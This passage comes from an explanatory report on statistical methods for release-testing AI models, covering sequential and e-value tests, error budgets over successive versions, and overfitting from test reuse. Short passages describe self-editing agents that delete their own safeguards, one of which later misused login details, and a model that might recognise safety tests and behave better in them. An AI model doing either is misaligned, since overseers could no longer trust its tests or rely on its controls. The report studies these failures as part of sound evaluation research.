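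The table compares this test with the planned five-look tests. It shows the largest number of harmful answers with which a model passes.

| Prompts so far | Betting on 7% | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 9 | 10 | 3 |
| 400 | 25 | 27 | 23 |
| 600 | 42 | 44 | 43 |
| 800 | 59 | 61 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 76 | 79 | 83 |

The betting marks are only slightly stricter than Pocock's, even though the tester may check them after every prompt. A model whose true rate is at the limit would pass within the first 1,000 prompts about 4.4% of the time. A model with a true rate of 7% would pass about 89% of the time, compared with 96% for a single test of 1,000 prompts.

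The tester may also continue past 1,000 prompts, which a planned test doesn't allow. A developer whose model has given harmful answers to 8.6% of prompts by then has 49p left and may carry on. The developer would reach £20 after another 500 prompts only if the model gave at most 32 harmful answers to them, a rate of 6.4%. The extra prompts don't give the developer a fresh chance to pass, because the model has to make up for its poor start.

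However, a badly chosen bet can waste data. Betting on 7% makes the capital grow in the long run only if the true rate is below about 8.4%. A model at 9% is safe by the developer's standard, but the capital would tend to shrink, so the model would probably never pass, however long the test ran. The tester could adjust the bet as answers come in, or bet on a rate closer to 10%, though the capital would then grow more slowly for very safe models.

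### What the freedom to stop costs

Sokolova and Sokolov measured the loss of power in simulated drug trials with up to 200 patients in each group, 20 looks at the data and an error limit of 2.5%. When the drug raised the response rate from 30% to 45%, an O'Brien–Fleming type of test detected the improvement 86% of the time and an e-value test 72% of the time. With five looks, the figures were 87% and 69%. The gap was about 2 percentage points when the drug raised the response rate from 10% to 30%, but about 28 points when it raised the rate from 30% to 40%. Staking 10% of the capital each time, instead of the best stake of 31%, reduced the e-value test's power from 72% to 12%.

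The e-value test's actual error rate with 20 looks was 1.2%, so it left half of the allowance unused. Brannath and Fischer (2026), in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs*, explain why it is hard to use the whole allowance. They prove that e-value tests are formally equivalent to adaptive designs, which let researchers change a clinical trial partway through.

The link between them is the chance, given the data so far, that the rest of a planned test would produce a false pass. Dividing this chance by the error limit gives the tester's capital. For example, if a 5% test now has a 15% chance of wrongly passing a model at the limit, the capital is £3. The tester may replace the rest of the test with any other whose false-pass rate is at most 15%. A planned 5% test that uses its whole error budget ends with either £20 or nothing, so a failed test leaves no capital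 for continuing. A test that keeps some capital for continuing has not used its whole budget. According to Brannath and Fischer, no test can fully achieve both aims.

A developer that can commit to a maximum number of prompts and a few looks at the data should therefore usually prefer a planned test. An e-value test is better when the developer can't predict how much data it will need, or when outsiders doubt that it kept to its schedule. A developer that runs both and accepts whichever passes first would have to split the allowed error rate between them.

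A test can also allow unlimited looks without e-values. Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff (2024), in *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance*, propose requiring a significant result at several looks before the test can end. If a false pass takes three chance results instead of one, each look can use three times the significance level. This requires no assumptions about the correlation between looks, but the tester may have to continue after the first significant result. Requiring significance at a fifth of all looks can make the test up to 20% longer.

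A tester who wants an estimate as well as a verdict can use a confidence sequence, which gives an interval at every look at the data. The tester bets separately against each possible true rate, and each interval contains the rates whose bets have not yet reached £20. The bet against the actual rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching £20, so there is at least a 95% chance that every interval contains that rate. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. In one of Sokolova and Sokolov's simulations, with 2,000 patients in each group, the interval for a difference in death rates was 9.4 percentage points wide, while an ordinary 95% interval for a trial of that size would be about 5.3 points.

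In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) build confidence sequences for a new model's score on a fixed set of questions. They use earlier models' results to choose the questions that should narrow the interval fastest.

### Does the stopping rule change the evidence?

Many Bayesian statisticians reject any statistical penalty for stopping freely. Suppose two developers each report 84 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts. One planned to run exactly 1,000, while the other checked after every prompt and stopped the first time the result met the ordinary 5% significance threshold. For any true rate *r*, the probability of either developer's exact sequence of answers is *r*⁸⁴(1 − *r*)⁹¹⁶, so the second developer's stopping rule doesn't change how well each possible rate predicts the answers.

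Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage concluded in 1963 that the rule for ending data collection is irrelevant to interpreting the data. James Berger and Robert Wolpert defended the same idea, the stopping rule principle, in their 1988 book *The Likelihood Principle*. Error statisticians, including the philosopher Deborah Mayo, disagree. In their view, a result is good evidence for a claim only if the procedure would probably have given a different result if the claim had been false. The second developer's procedure would eventually have passed a model at the limit, so they would consider its pass weak evidence.

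A Bayesian reader has some protection against a developer that stops when it likes. Suppose the reader thinks a model has a 20% chance of being safe, and the developer keeps testing until the reader is 90% sure. Before the test, the reader's expected probability after any amount of testing must also be 20%, because a reader who expected to become more confident should already be more confident. If the reader reaches 90% with probability *x*, then 0.9*x* can't exceed 0.2, so *x* is at most 22%. In general, a reader who starts at probability *p* has at most a *p*/*q* chance of ever reaching *q*. This is the argument behind Ville's inequality, with the reader's probability in place of a bettor's money.

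The 22% includes models that are safe. In the extreme case, the developer convinces the reader about all of the 20% of models that are safe and another 2.2% that are not. The reader is then wrong about one in ten of the models that seem 90% likely to be safe, as the 90% implies.

The developer still gains something from choosing when to stop, even if it hides nothing. The economists Brocas and Carrillo analysed this in *Influence through ignorance* (2007). The working-paper version, *A Theory of Influence*, describes one person who decides how much evidence to collect and another, with conflicting interests, who acts on it. All the evidence becomes public immediately, yet the first person benefits from being able to stop collecting it. The working paper compares this to a committee chair's power to prolong a discussion or call a vote. According to a summary from the University of Southern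 California (USC), competing sources of information weaken this effect and can sometimes eliminate it. For AI, this is a reason to let outside testers continue after the developer has stopped.

The *p*/*q* limit depends on the reader seeing every result, since a developer that leaves out bad batches can push the reader's probability as high as it likes. It also depends on the reader's starting probability, or prior, being right. Suppose only 2% of such models are safe, but the reader assumes 20%. In the same extreme case, the developer would convince the reader that the safe 2% are safe, along with another 2.7% or so that are not. More than half of the models that seemed 90% likely to be safe would be unsafe.

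In practice, many Bayesian analyses use default priors, which researchers choose for convenience or by convention. De Heide and Grünwald (2020), in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*, responded to the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder, who had argued that optional stopping causes Bayesians no problem. By varying and extending Rouder's simulations, they showed that the protection can break down under default or pragmatic priors, which they say covers most practical uses of Bayes factors. (A Bayes factor measures how much the data should shift the odds between two hypotheses.)

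Even with a correct prior, the Bayesian guarantee differs from a limit on false passes. Moving from 20% to 90% takes a Bayes factor of 36, since the odds go from 1:4 to 9:1. By Ville's inequality, at most 1 in 36 unsafe models (2.8%) will reach that factor, on average over the reader's prior. The bound holds only on average because, as Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) point out in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, that is generally the only sense in which a Bayes factor is an e-value. A model just above the limit could pass much more often than 2.8% of the time, while a model at 40% would hardly ever pass. The average would be of little use to a developer whose unsafe models tend to be just above the limit.

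A Bayesian stopping rule doesn't automatically keep false positives low. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulations, a rule that stopped as soon as the drug seemed more than 97.5% likely to be better gave false positives in 13.5% of trials of a useless drug. That rate is consistent with the *p*/*q* limit, which allows a reader starting at 50% up to a 51% chance of reaching 97.5%. To keep the rate within 2.5%, they had to raise the threshold to about 99.8%, and the power was then 69%, slightly below that of the e-value test.

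The error-rate guarantee seems more useful for a release test. The developer and its critics often disagree about how likely a new model is to be safe, so a guarantee that relies on one side's prior won't settle much. An e-value test also gives the developer most of the freedom that the Bayesian side wanted.

### Auditing with questions chosen along the way

A tester looking for dangerous behaviour often wants to use earlier answers to choose the next question and decide when to stop. In May 2026, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues published a method for this in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs on which the system scores below a chosen threshold. In their experiments, the group had to make up at least 5% of all inputs.

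The method tests two opposing null hypotheses with separate bets. The first is that the system has no failure mode. The bet against this claim makes money when the system answers wrongly, and reaching £20 means the audit has found a failure. The second is that the auditor's strategy will have settled on a failure mode by a set number of questions, such as 40. From then on, the bet against this claim makes money when the system answers well, and reaching £20 means the system passes. At most one of the two claims can be true, so the auditor can test each at the full 5% error limit instead of splitting it between them. The researchers also prove that the auditor cannot avoid waiting for the set number of questions, because no anytime-valid test's chance of correctly declaring a pass before then can exceed its error limit.

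In the first experiment, the researchers simulated a system's results on 448 hard science questions and lowered its accuracy in chemistry. An automated auditor predicted where the system was weak and updated its predictions after each answer. It detected failures considerably more often than strategies fixed in advance. An auditor that already knew the weak spot could finish in 15 to 25 questions.

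The second experiment used a real system that extracts details such as housing problems from clinical notes. The system agreed with human experts 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and 11 categories fell below the 83% threshold. The auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories. The version that adjusted its bets as it learned and allowed for a slow start found the problem most often and with the fewest questions, apart from an auditor told in advance which categories were weak.

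The method limits false alarms and false passes to 5% each, but a pass counts as false only if the auditor's strategy would have found a failure. If the strategy is poor, a system with a serious failure can pass without counting as a false pass. This happened frequently with the fixed strategies in the first experiment. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass implies that the system has no failure mode only if the strategy is guaranteed to find one eventually, and only in the limit of a very large budget. A developer that chose a weak auditor could therefore pass an unsafe model without breaking any statistical rule. The method also can't estimate the system's average performance, because the auditor seeks out difficult cases.

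### Stopping when the estimate is precise

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses optional stopping mainly to save money. Some of its tests now require hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments a model processes), according to AISI's *Optimal stopping*. Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes the institute's open-source tool, optstop, which ends a test once the score is precise enough.

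Optstop calculates a Bayesian credible interval, a range that by default has a 97% probability of containing the true score, given the model and prior. In the main experiment, testing stopped when the interval was less than 5 percentage points wide or had nearly stopped shrinking. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, because a rare success at a dangerous task may be the most important result.

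Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of score with three levels of performance. Most settings had 200 questions with 10 repetitions each. Pilditch ran every test to the end and recorded where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs, and the scores at the stopping points differed from the full scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and 2.2 at most. None of the nine settings had a success rate low enough to trigger the safeguard for rare successes, so Pilditch tested the safeguard separately.

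These results are about precision, and optstop doesn't limit false passes. If a model scored 9% in the release test, with independent prompts and an ordinary 97% interval, testing would stop after roughly 620 prompts, when the interval had narrowed to 5 points. It would then run from 6.5% to 11.5%, so the test wouldn't establish whether the model was below the 10% limit. Testing would stop after about 490 prompts at a score of 7% and about 740 at a score of 11%, so a model that looks safe is also tested on fewer prompts that could show it isn't.

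A developer could add its own rule and pass the model only if the whole interval was below 10%. The false-pass rate would then depend on how often the intervals miss the true value. In Pilditch's simulations of pass/fail questions that varied moderately in difficulty, nominal 94% intervals missed the true value about 20% of the time instead of 6%. Pilditch attributes this to the limited data and states that the tool guarantees the width of the interval, not how often it contains the true value. That guarantee is reasonable for deciding how much computing time to use, but too weak for approving a release.

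Pilditch also warns that optstop's decisions may be invalid if the model drifts during the test. E-value tests similarly need the model to stay much the same, because answers from an earlier version are weak evidence about one that training has substantially changed. A developer that retrains its model after a poor result therefore can't simply carry over its capital and keep betting.

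## What changes when each test is run on a new version of the model?

A developer that retrains its model after a failed test gets a new version with its own true rate of harmful answers, so it can't simply pool the old results with the new ones. Suppose one version has a true rate of 5% and gives 25 harmful answers to 500 prompts. Further training to improve its programming skills then raises the rate to 11%, and the new version gives 55 harmful answers to another 500 prompts. The pooled total is 80 in 1,000, below the pass mark of 84. Pooling like this would pass the 11% version about 70% of the time, while a test using only the new version's 500 answers would pass it less than 1% of the time. Pooling can also penalise a developer that has fixed a problem. If retraining cuts the rate from 14% to 7%, the pooled score will be about 10.5%, and the improved version will fail because of the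 old version's answers.

Successive versions that answer different prompts also lack the correlation between looks that Pocock's rule relies on. That correlation is why the rule can allow a 1.69% error rate at each of five looks instead of 1%. The table shows the chance of at least one false pass when the true rate is always exactly at the limit.

| Error rate allowed at each test | Five looks at one version | Five versions, fresh prompts |
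|---|---|---|
| 5% (no adjustment) | 13% | 22.6% |
| 1.69% (Pocock) | 5% | 8.2% |
| 1% (equal split) | 3% | 4.9% |

O'Brien–Fleming thresholds do no better than Pocock's, giving a total error rate of 7.7% over five versions. Splitting the error budget equally leaves about two-fifths of it unused when the tests are repeated looks at accumulating data, but uses almost all of it when each test is a separate attempt on a new version.

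A developer can still take several looks at the data within each attempt. It decides how much of the false-positive budget the attempt gets, then divides that amount among the looks with an alpha-spending function. In a betting test, £1 has to grow to £100 if the attempt is allowed a 1% false-positive rate, instead of the £20 required at 5%.

### A budget for an unlimited series of attempts

An equal split works only if the developer knows how many attempts it will make. *Online control of the familywise error rate* (Tian and Ramdas, 2019) covers the case where new hypotheses keep arriving and nobody knows how many there will be. Its methods limit the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive in the whole series.

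The simplest method is to fix an endless list of weights that add up to 1, and to give each attempt its weight times the budget. As with the Bonferroni correction, the total chance of a false pass then stays within the budget, however long the series runs. (Tian and Ramdas call this Alpha-Spending, but it is different from Lan and DeMets's function for looks at one model.)

One common list gives attempt *r* a weight of 1/(*r*(*r* + 1)), so the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. If the first attempt is numbered *k* = 0, the formula becomes 1/((*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)). Each weight equals 1/*r* − 1/(*r* + 1), so most terms cancel and the first *n* weights add up to 1 − 1/(*n* + 1). Another list uses 6/(π²*r*²), which adds up to 1 because the sum of 1/*r*² over all positive whole numbers is π²/6.

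Later attempts get very little of the budget and so need more data. Suppose the limit is a harm rate of 0.1%, as it might be for a very dangerous kind of answer, and a model must give no harmful answers at all to pass. A model exactly at the limit gets through *n* prompts with probability 0.999ⁿ. For a single 5% test, this means the developer needs about 3,000 prompts. With a 5% budget for the whole series, it needs more:

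| Attempt | Level under 1/(*r*(*r* + 1)) | Prompts | Level under 6/(π²*r*²) | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 3,700 | 3.0% | 3,500 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 4,800 | 0.76% | 4,900 |
| 5 | 0.17% | 6,400 | 0.12% | 6,700 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 7,700 | 0.030% | 8,100 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 12,200 | 0.0003% | 12,700 |

The number of prompts grows only with the logarithm of the attempt number, so the hundredth attempt needs about four times as many as a single test. But the extra prompts make safe models fail more often. A model that gives harmful answers at a true rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, has a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 prompts without one, but only about a 45% chance of getting through 8,100.

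The effect is similar with the 10% limit. On the tenth attempt under the 6/(π²*r*²) schedule, the pass mark for 1,000 prompts falls from 84 harmful answers to 67. A model with a true rate of 7% then passes about 38% of the time instead of 96%, and the developer would need roughly 2,500 prompts to bring the pass rate back to 96%. A developer that can commit to a maximum of ten attempts should probably split the budget equally among them. In the 0.1% example, each attempt would then need about 5,300 prompts.

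### Which attempts to charge

The developer has to count every attempt against the budget, including failures. If failures didn't count, every new version would be treated as a first attempt and tested at the 3% level. With ten versions at the limit, the chance of at least one false pass would be about 27%, and it would rise with each further version.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) sets out bookkeeping rules for AI systems that modify themselves. The system numbers each attempt and reserves that attempt's share of the budget before any results are available. An attempt that fails or stops partway keeps its number, and restarting the program must not reset the count.

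However, a developer doesn't need to count every test it runs during training against its allowed error rate. Wu and colleagues let the system screen candidates on separate development data, and count only confirmation tests on fresh data. An AI developer could likewise test dozens of checkpoints informally and count only the release tests, but it couldn't use the screening scores as evidence that a model is safe to release. In one of Wu and colleagues' simulations, a system adopted changes to a numerical method after screening them on only eight tasks. In 76.5% of the 40-round runs, it adopted at least one change that brought no improvement.

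The developer may use anything it learns from a failure to design the next version, as long as it freezes that version before drawing new prompts. Freezing fixes the version's true rate. If that rate is above the limit, the chance of passing is at most the attempt's share of the budget, however the developer arrived at the version. A pass covers only the frozen checkpoint, so a model produced by repeating the same training with a different random seed needs its own attempt.

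When a version passes, later tests can reuse that test's share of the error budget, as in Tian and Ramdas's "online fallback" method. This doesn't raise the limit on the probability of at least one false pass. If the version was safe, the pass was correct and the test used none of the budget. If it was unsafe, the series already contains a false pass, and further ones don't affect whether there is at least one. When a version fails, later tests can't reuse its share, because the version may have been unsafe and the test could have passed it by mistake.

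In their simulations, the gain was negligible when true positives arrived at random but noticeable when they clustered at the start. Another of their methods, ADDIS-Spending, was much more powerful. It saves budget when many hypotheses are false or when results fall far on the wrong side, but it requires independent or nearly independent tests.

A developer with several finished candidates can also fix an order in advance, test each candidate at the full 5% level and stop at the first failure. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) describes this rule. A false pass can occur only if the earliest unsafe candidate in the order passes, so the chance of any false pass is at most 5%. The rule suits a developer that is confident in its first few candidates. It doesn't help after a failure, and Zhang and colleagues would then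 keep the existing model in use and treat any repaired version as a new attempt that needs new data.

### Continual validation

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, October 2026) applies a lifetime budget to AI agents that analyse data. One of these agents decides whether two drug products deliver the same amount of active substance to the body. Its most serious error is to declare them equivalent when they are not, and the researchers wanted the risk of this to be at most 5% for every decision. Developers keep changing such agents, and a single change can greatly affect the error rate. The paper cites an earlier agent whose false-positive rate on one benchmark rose from 8.2% to 78% when its developers replaced one Claude model with another.

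The method, called continual validation, puts each proposed version through these steps:

1. The validator freezes the version, including its model, prompts, tools and code.
2. It simulates new datasets in a range of scenarios where the correct decision is "not equivalent".
3. It runs the new version and a fixed reference analysis on the same datasets.
4. For each scenario, it calculates an upper confidence bound on the version's false-positive rate. The bound for update *r* may be wrong with a probability given by the 6/(π²*r*²) schedule.
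5. It deploys the version if the bound is at most 4.52% in every scenario. Otherwise the current version stays in use. Either way, whoever proposed the update learns the outcome.

The validator reserves a fifth of the total 0.5% budget for errors about the reference analysis and spreads the rest over the updates. By adding up these shares, Sun and colleagues prove that the probability of *ever* deploying a version with a false-positive rate above 4.52% in a tested scenario is at most 0.5%, regardless of how many updates there are or how anyone chooses them. The threshold is 4.52% rather than 5% to leave room for this remaining risk. Even if a bad version that got through were always wrong, the overall risk for a decision would be 4.52% + 0.5% × 95.48%, or about 5%.

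The validator doesn't divide an update's share among the scenarios, although there may be dozens. A bad version exceeds the limit in at least one scenario, and it can't be deployed without a lucky result there. Adding scenarios doesn't make it more likely to pass. Similarly, if a model must pass a release test on every one of several kinds of harm, the developer can test each at the attempt's full level. The developer needs a correction only when passing any one of several tests would be enough, as with several candidate models.

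Sun and colleagues tested the method on the drug agent and on an agent that decides whether to launch new features in a shopping app. Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer, proposing one update in each of ten rounds to try to make the agent detect more true effects. The researchers repeated this 20 times for each method of approving updates. Without validation, false-positive rates reached 9.8% for the drug agent and 18.3% for the shopping agent. With continual validation, they never exceeded 4.5% and 4.4%, and the final agents kept 82% and 96% of the power achievable with an ideal validator that knew every version's error rate almost exactly.

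Approving only updates that showed a significant gain in power was no safer than approving every update. In the shopping example it was worse, with a false-positive rate of 81.7% in one run, because the easiest way to detect more true effects is to declare effects more often, which also produces more false positives.

In one run, Claude proposed checking the shopping data every day, which raised the false-positive rate to 17%. The validator rejected the update. Claude then devised a rule, close to a group sequential test, that allowed an early launch only for very strong results and adjusted the threshold on the final day.

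These strong results come from agents that were unusually easy to test. The validator could generate as many datasets as it needed and had the right answer for each. It could also evaluate the agents' decision rules directly as code, without running the language model. Testing for harmful answers requires running the model itself, and often a grader that can make mistakes. The theorem also assumes that a version can't distinguish simulated studies from real ones. A model that recognised safety tests and behaved better in them would break this assumption. The guarantee covers only the scenarios that the validator simulates. In the drug example, though, the deployed versions stayed within 5% in 666 of 690 other scenarios, and the highest rate was 5.8%.

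The comparison with a reference analysis could be useful for release tests. At the first update, a version with a false-positive rate of 4% needs about 28,000 simulated studies per scenario to have a 90% chance of passing on its own results. If the reference has the same 4% rate and the new version never gives a false positive where the reference doesn't, about 1,400 are enough. A developer with a thoroughly tested older model could run both models on the same prompts and count the harmful answers that only the new one gives. If there are few, the developer could establish the new model's safety with much less data.

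### Reusing data from the version already in use

Old data can sometimes help judge a new version. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, November 2026) presents Dejavu, a method for testing the controllers of robots and similar systems. These controllers learn in a simulator before they operate in the real world.

While a safe controller runs the real system, Dejavu records its actions and the penalties for unsafe events, such as entering a hazardous area. It then weights these records by how likely a new controller would be to take the same actions. If the new controller is twice as likely as the old one to take a recorded action, that step gets a weight of 2, and a sequence of steps gets the product of its steps' weights. The weighted average penalty estimates the new controller's average penalty before it has ever run the real system. A betting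 test turns this into an upper bound that stays valid however often it is checked, and Dejavu promotes the new controller once the bound falls below the safety limit.

Dejavu releases its error budget in shares that follow the schedule 1/((*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)). Each controller in use gets one share, which covers all the candidates that try to replace it. When a candidate passes, the level it was tested at goes to the first test of the next round, as in online fallback. During an unbroken run of passes, the level for each new test settles at about 65% of the whole budget instead of shrinking towards zero.

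The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- The cost of each step has a known maximum.
- The weights stay below a known cap, so the new controller can't behave too differently from the old one.
- Nobody trains or chooses a candidate using real-world records or test outcomes from the controller now in use.
- The initial controller is safe, or has passed a test of its own.

If these hold and the recorded runs are independent, the probability of ever deploying an unsafe controller is at most the budget plus the probability that the first controller was unsafe. In the experiments, this limit was 7.5% + 2.5%, or 10%. Tangri and Calliess used three simulated tasks, with training simulators they had made misleadingly optimistic: running under a speed limit, steering around hazards and crossing an icy grid. Over 20 runs of each task, Dejavu stayed within its lifetime limit and earned more reward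 than the other safe methods. A method that learned directly in the "real" environment earned the most reward but frequently deployed unsafe controllers.

The third assumption would be awkward for an AI developer, who wants to use a failed test to decide what to fix. Continual validation allows this because it draws new data for every version. Dejavu needs less data because it tests the next candidate on the same records after a refusal, but whoever trains that candidate must not learn from those records. Reweighting would probably also work badly for long answers from a language model, because an answer can contain hundreds of tokens, and small differences in the probability of each one multiply into extreme weights.

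### How "no worse than the last version" can drift

The idea of an error budget for model updates goes back to work on medical software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had traditionally approved only "locked" algorithms, which don't change after approval. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers specify in advance how they would update their software and check the changes. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) compared several rules for approving such updates automatically.

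They were especially worried about "bio-creep", a problem known from drug trials. A trial often aims to show that a new drug is worse than the existing one by no more than some margin. If each new drug then becomes the standard for the next, a series of drugs, each slightly worse than the last, can be approved even if no individual test goes wrong.

Feng and colleagues simulated a manufacturer whose updates kept making its diagnostic software slightly worse. Each new version lost 2.5 percentage points on either sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), and gained 1.25 points on the other. The margin for acceptable loss was 5 points. A rule that compared each version only with the last approved one let through about nine updates, and sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5%. When each version had to be acceptable compared with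 every previously approved version, about one update got through and sensitivity stayed near 78%.

The stricter rule delayed good updates somewhat. In a simulation where every proposed version was 4 points better than the current one, sensitivity averaged about 75% over the whole period, compared with 77% under the rule based only on the last version. That seems a small loss in exchange for preventing the decline, although real updates are rarely so uniformly good or bad.

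A release test with a fixed limit of 10% can't drift in this way. But AI developers often compare a new model with its predecessor, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A developer that released every model that was "not significantly worse" than the last would risk bio-creep, and would be using a weaker standard than the medical one. Zhang and colleagues simulated a harmful update that was slightly worse than acceptable on one of 32 groups of tasks, with 512 examples per group. A rule that released updates unless it detected harm released this one 99.7% of the time, compared with 2.6% for a rule that required evidence of acceptable performance on every group. Less data makes the lenient rule easier to pass and the strict rule harder. In the paper's digit-recognition experiments, the strict rule rejected every update because there was too little data.

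Updates can also weaken protections that the test doesn't measure. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) studied AI agents that edit their own instructions and keep an edit if it improves their performance on a batch of tasks. The instructions contained four overlapping safeguards. Deleting one usually caused no visible harm, because another still blocked the dangerous action. In one setting, agents that kept any apparent improvement lost effective protection in five of six runs, while agents that required a statistically significant improvement never lost it.

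When the safeguards slowed the work, however, removing them brought a real improvement, and a good test detected it. At one level of slowdown, all six agents that tested edits on 20 tasks stayed protected, while all six that used 40 tasks lost their protection. The larger tests were better at detecting small gains, so they approved more deletions. Limiting false claims of improvement therefore doesn't limit harm. A direct safety test can also miss the loss of a backup safeguard. Under one agent's final instructions, the original model misused login details in 2.5% of runs, but a weaker model did so in 57.5%.

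These budgets also depend on the test cases continuing to come from the same population. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that online testing procedures lose their guarantee when the data shift over time. For chatbots, a shift is likely whenever users discover new jailbreaks. If fresh test cases are scarce, a developer may want to reuse old ones, but reuse requires the additional precautions that *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) develops for medical algorithms.

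### How many passing models are unsafe?

With a 5% error limit, more than 5% of the models that pass can be unsafe. Suppose 80% of the versions that developers submit for release tests are unsafe. If 5% of the unsafe versions pass by luck and half of the safe versions pass, then out of 1,000 submissions, 40 unsafe versions and 100 safe ones pass, so about 29% of the passing models are unsafe.

A stricter test reduces this share only if enough safe versions still pass. With a 1% error rate, 8 unsafe versions pass. If half of the safe versions still pass, the unsafe share falls to 7%. But if the developer runs no extra prompts and the pass rate for safe versions drops to 10%, only 20 safe versions pass, and the unsafe share is 29% again.

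A lifetime budget has the same limitation. If 100 developers each follow a 5% budget but never build a safe model, up to five on average will release a model, and every model released will be unsafe. To estimate the risk of a particular model that has passed, a reader also needs to know how often developers submit unsafe ones.

A regulator or developer could instead limit the expected number of false passes, or the expected share of passes that are false, known as the false discovery rate. The choice makes a large difference. With 100 submissions at the rates in the 29% example, and all the unsafe versions exactly at the limit, the chance of at least one false pass is 98%, the expected number of false passes is 4, and the false discovery rate is about 28%.

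The probability of any false pass is never greater than the expected number of false passes, so a limit on the expected number is slightly stricter when both limits are set to the same figure. The schedules described above satisfy both limits because their shares add up to the budget. But the limit on the expected number can also be set above 1, which allows some errors over a long series. Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026) plan a series of updates this way in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*. They fix the expected number of updates that are worse than the versions they replace, then find the schedule with the best average performance. They are motivated partly by current FDA guidance, which lets manufacturers of AI medical devices plan changes in advance.

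A limit on the false discovery rate allows more errors when many submissions are safe, because each true pass makes room for more false ones. Feng and colleagues point out that a manufacturer could therefore inflate its number of approvals by switching back and forth between two acceptable versions. To prevent this, one of their rules gives a manufacturer extra allowance for errors only when a version is demonstrably better than the previous benchmark. An AI developer could similarly try to gain allowance by submitting trivial variations of a model it already knew to be safe.

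*PACE* (2026), a test for self-modifying agents, limits only the error rate of each decision. It reports that a correction based on the false discovery rate sometimes missed real improvements. Limiting each decision separately is reasonable when an agent can easily undo a bad change, but it is too weak for release tests. If each version at the limit has a 5% chance of falsely passing, the chance that at least one of 14 such versions passes is more than one half.

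For models that could cause severe and irreversible harm, limiting the chance of even one false pass seems the right choice, because a long record of safe releases doesn't compensate for one disaster. Limiting the false discovery rate is better suited to frequent, minor updates that a developer can quickly reverse.

Even a limit on the chance of any false pass depends on how long the series of tests lasts. Feng and colleagues found that a budget with no end date eventually leaves too little to approve good updates, a problem called "alpha-death". They let each test's use of the budget expire after a set period and suggest that human experts carry out a full review every couple of years. The FDA in effect starts a new budget with each clinical trial. An AI developer could start one with each product, but ten products with 5% each would have up to a 40% chance of at least one false pass if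 their tests were independent. The developer should fix the length of the series before the first attempt, because after a few failures it would have a reason to start a new series with a new budget.

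## What happens when the same test questions are used again?

An error budget for a series of model versions assumes that each version answers fresh prompts. Fresh prompts can be expensive, especially if experts have to write and check them, so developers often reuse the same test set across versions.

Reusing test questions does little harm by itself. If a developer finished ten versions before anyone drew the prompts, it could run all ten on the same 1,000 prompts, and an equal split of the 5% budget would still hold because the prompts would be a random sample for each version. Reuse becomes a problem when the developer uses one version's results to build the next. The new version then depends on which prompts happened to be in the set, so the set is no longer a random sample for it. Statisticians call this adaptive overfitting.

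In the extreme case, a developer trains its model on the 1,000 stored prompts until it refuses every one. The model scores 0%, but it might still give harmful answers to 30% of new prompts. A stricter pass mark wouldn't catch this, because any test that assumes fresh prompts will count the score as overwhelming evidence of safety. A model at the 10% limit has less than a 1 in 10⁴⁵ chance of responding to 1,000 fresh prompts without giving a harmful answer.

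A developer can also overfit without seeing the prompts. Suppose a model is exactly at the 10% limit, and the developer tries 40 small changes that don't affect its true rate of harmful answers. Each change alters the model's answers to four of the stored prompts, and each altered answer is as likely to get better as worse. The developer keeps a change only if the score improves. Each attempt therefore removes 0.75 harmful answers on average. If these gains add together, the expected number falls from 100 to 70, below the ordinary pass mark of 84. Counting all 41 tests and splitting the 5% budget equally among them would lower the mark only to 71, and the model would still pass about half the time. On fresh prompts, its expected number of harmful answers would still be 100.

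### Limiting what the developer learns

The main remedies limit what the developer learns about the test set. In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a "reusable holdout", a set of data that the developer can query only through a program. When the developer asks how well a model does, the program compares the model's scores on the training data and the holdout. If the two are close, it returns only the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout score with random noise added. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that barely depend on any single record. Because no single question has much effect on the answers, the developer can't easily fit a model to individual questions. This protection is guaranteed for only a limited number of noisy answers.

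In the same year, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, where teams submit many models to a public leaderboard. The Ladder gives a team a new score only if its latest model beats its previous best by a set margin, and rounds that score. With a margin of one percentage point, none of the 40 changes in the example would have produced a new score, because each could remove at most four harmful answers in 1,000.

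Jean Feng and colleagues adapted this approach to medical software in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022). Existing methods reported coarse results and split the error budget over all the modifications a developer might propose in response to those results. This is too cautious when most modifications are beneficial or very similar. Feng and colleagues' method reuses the budget from successful tests and accounts for the correlation between versions. In their experiments, it approved substantially more good modifications while still controlling the rate of bad approvals.

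### How much overfitting happens in practice?

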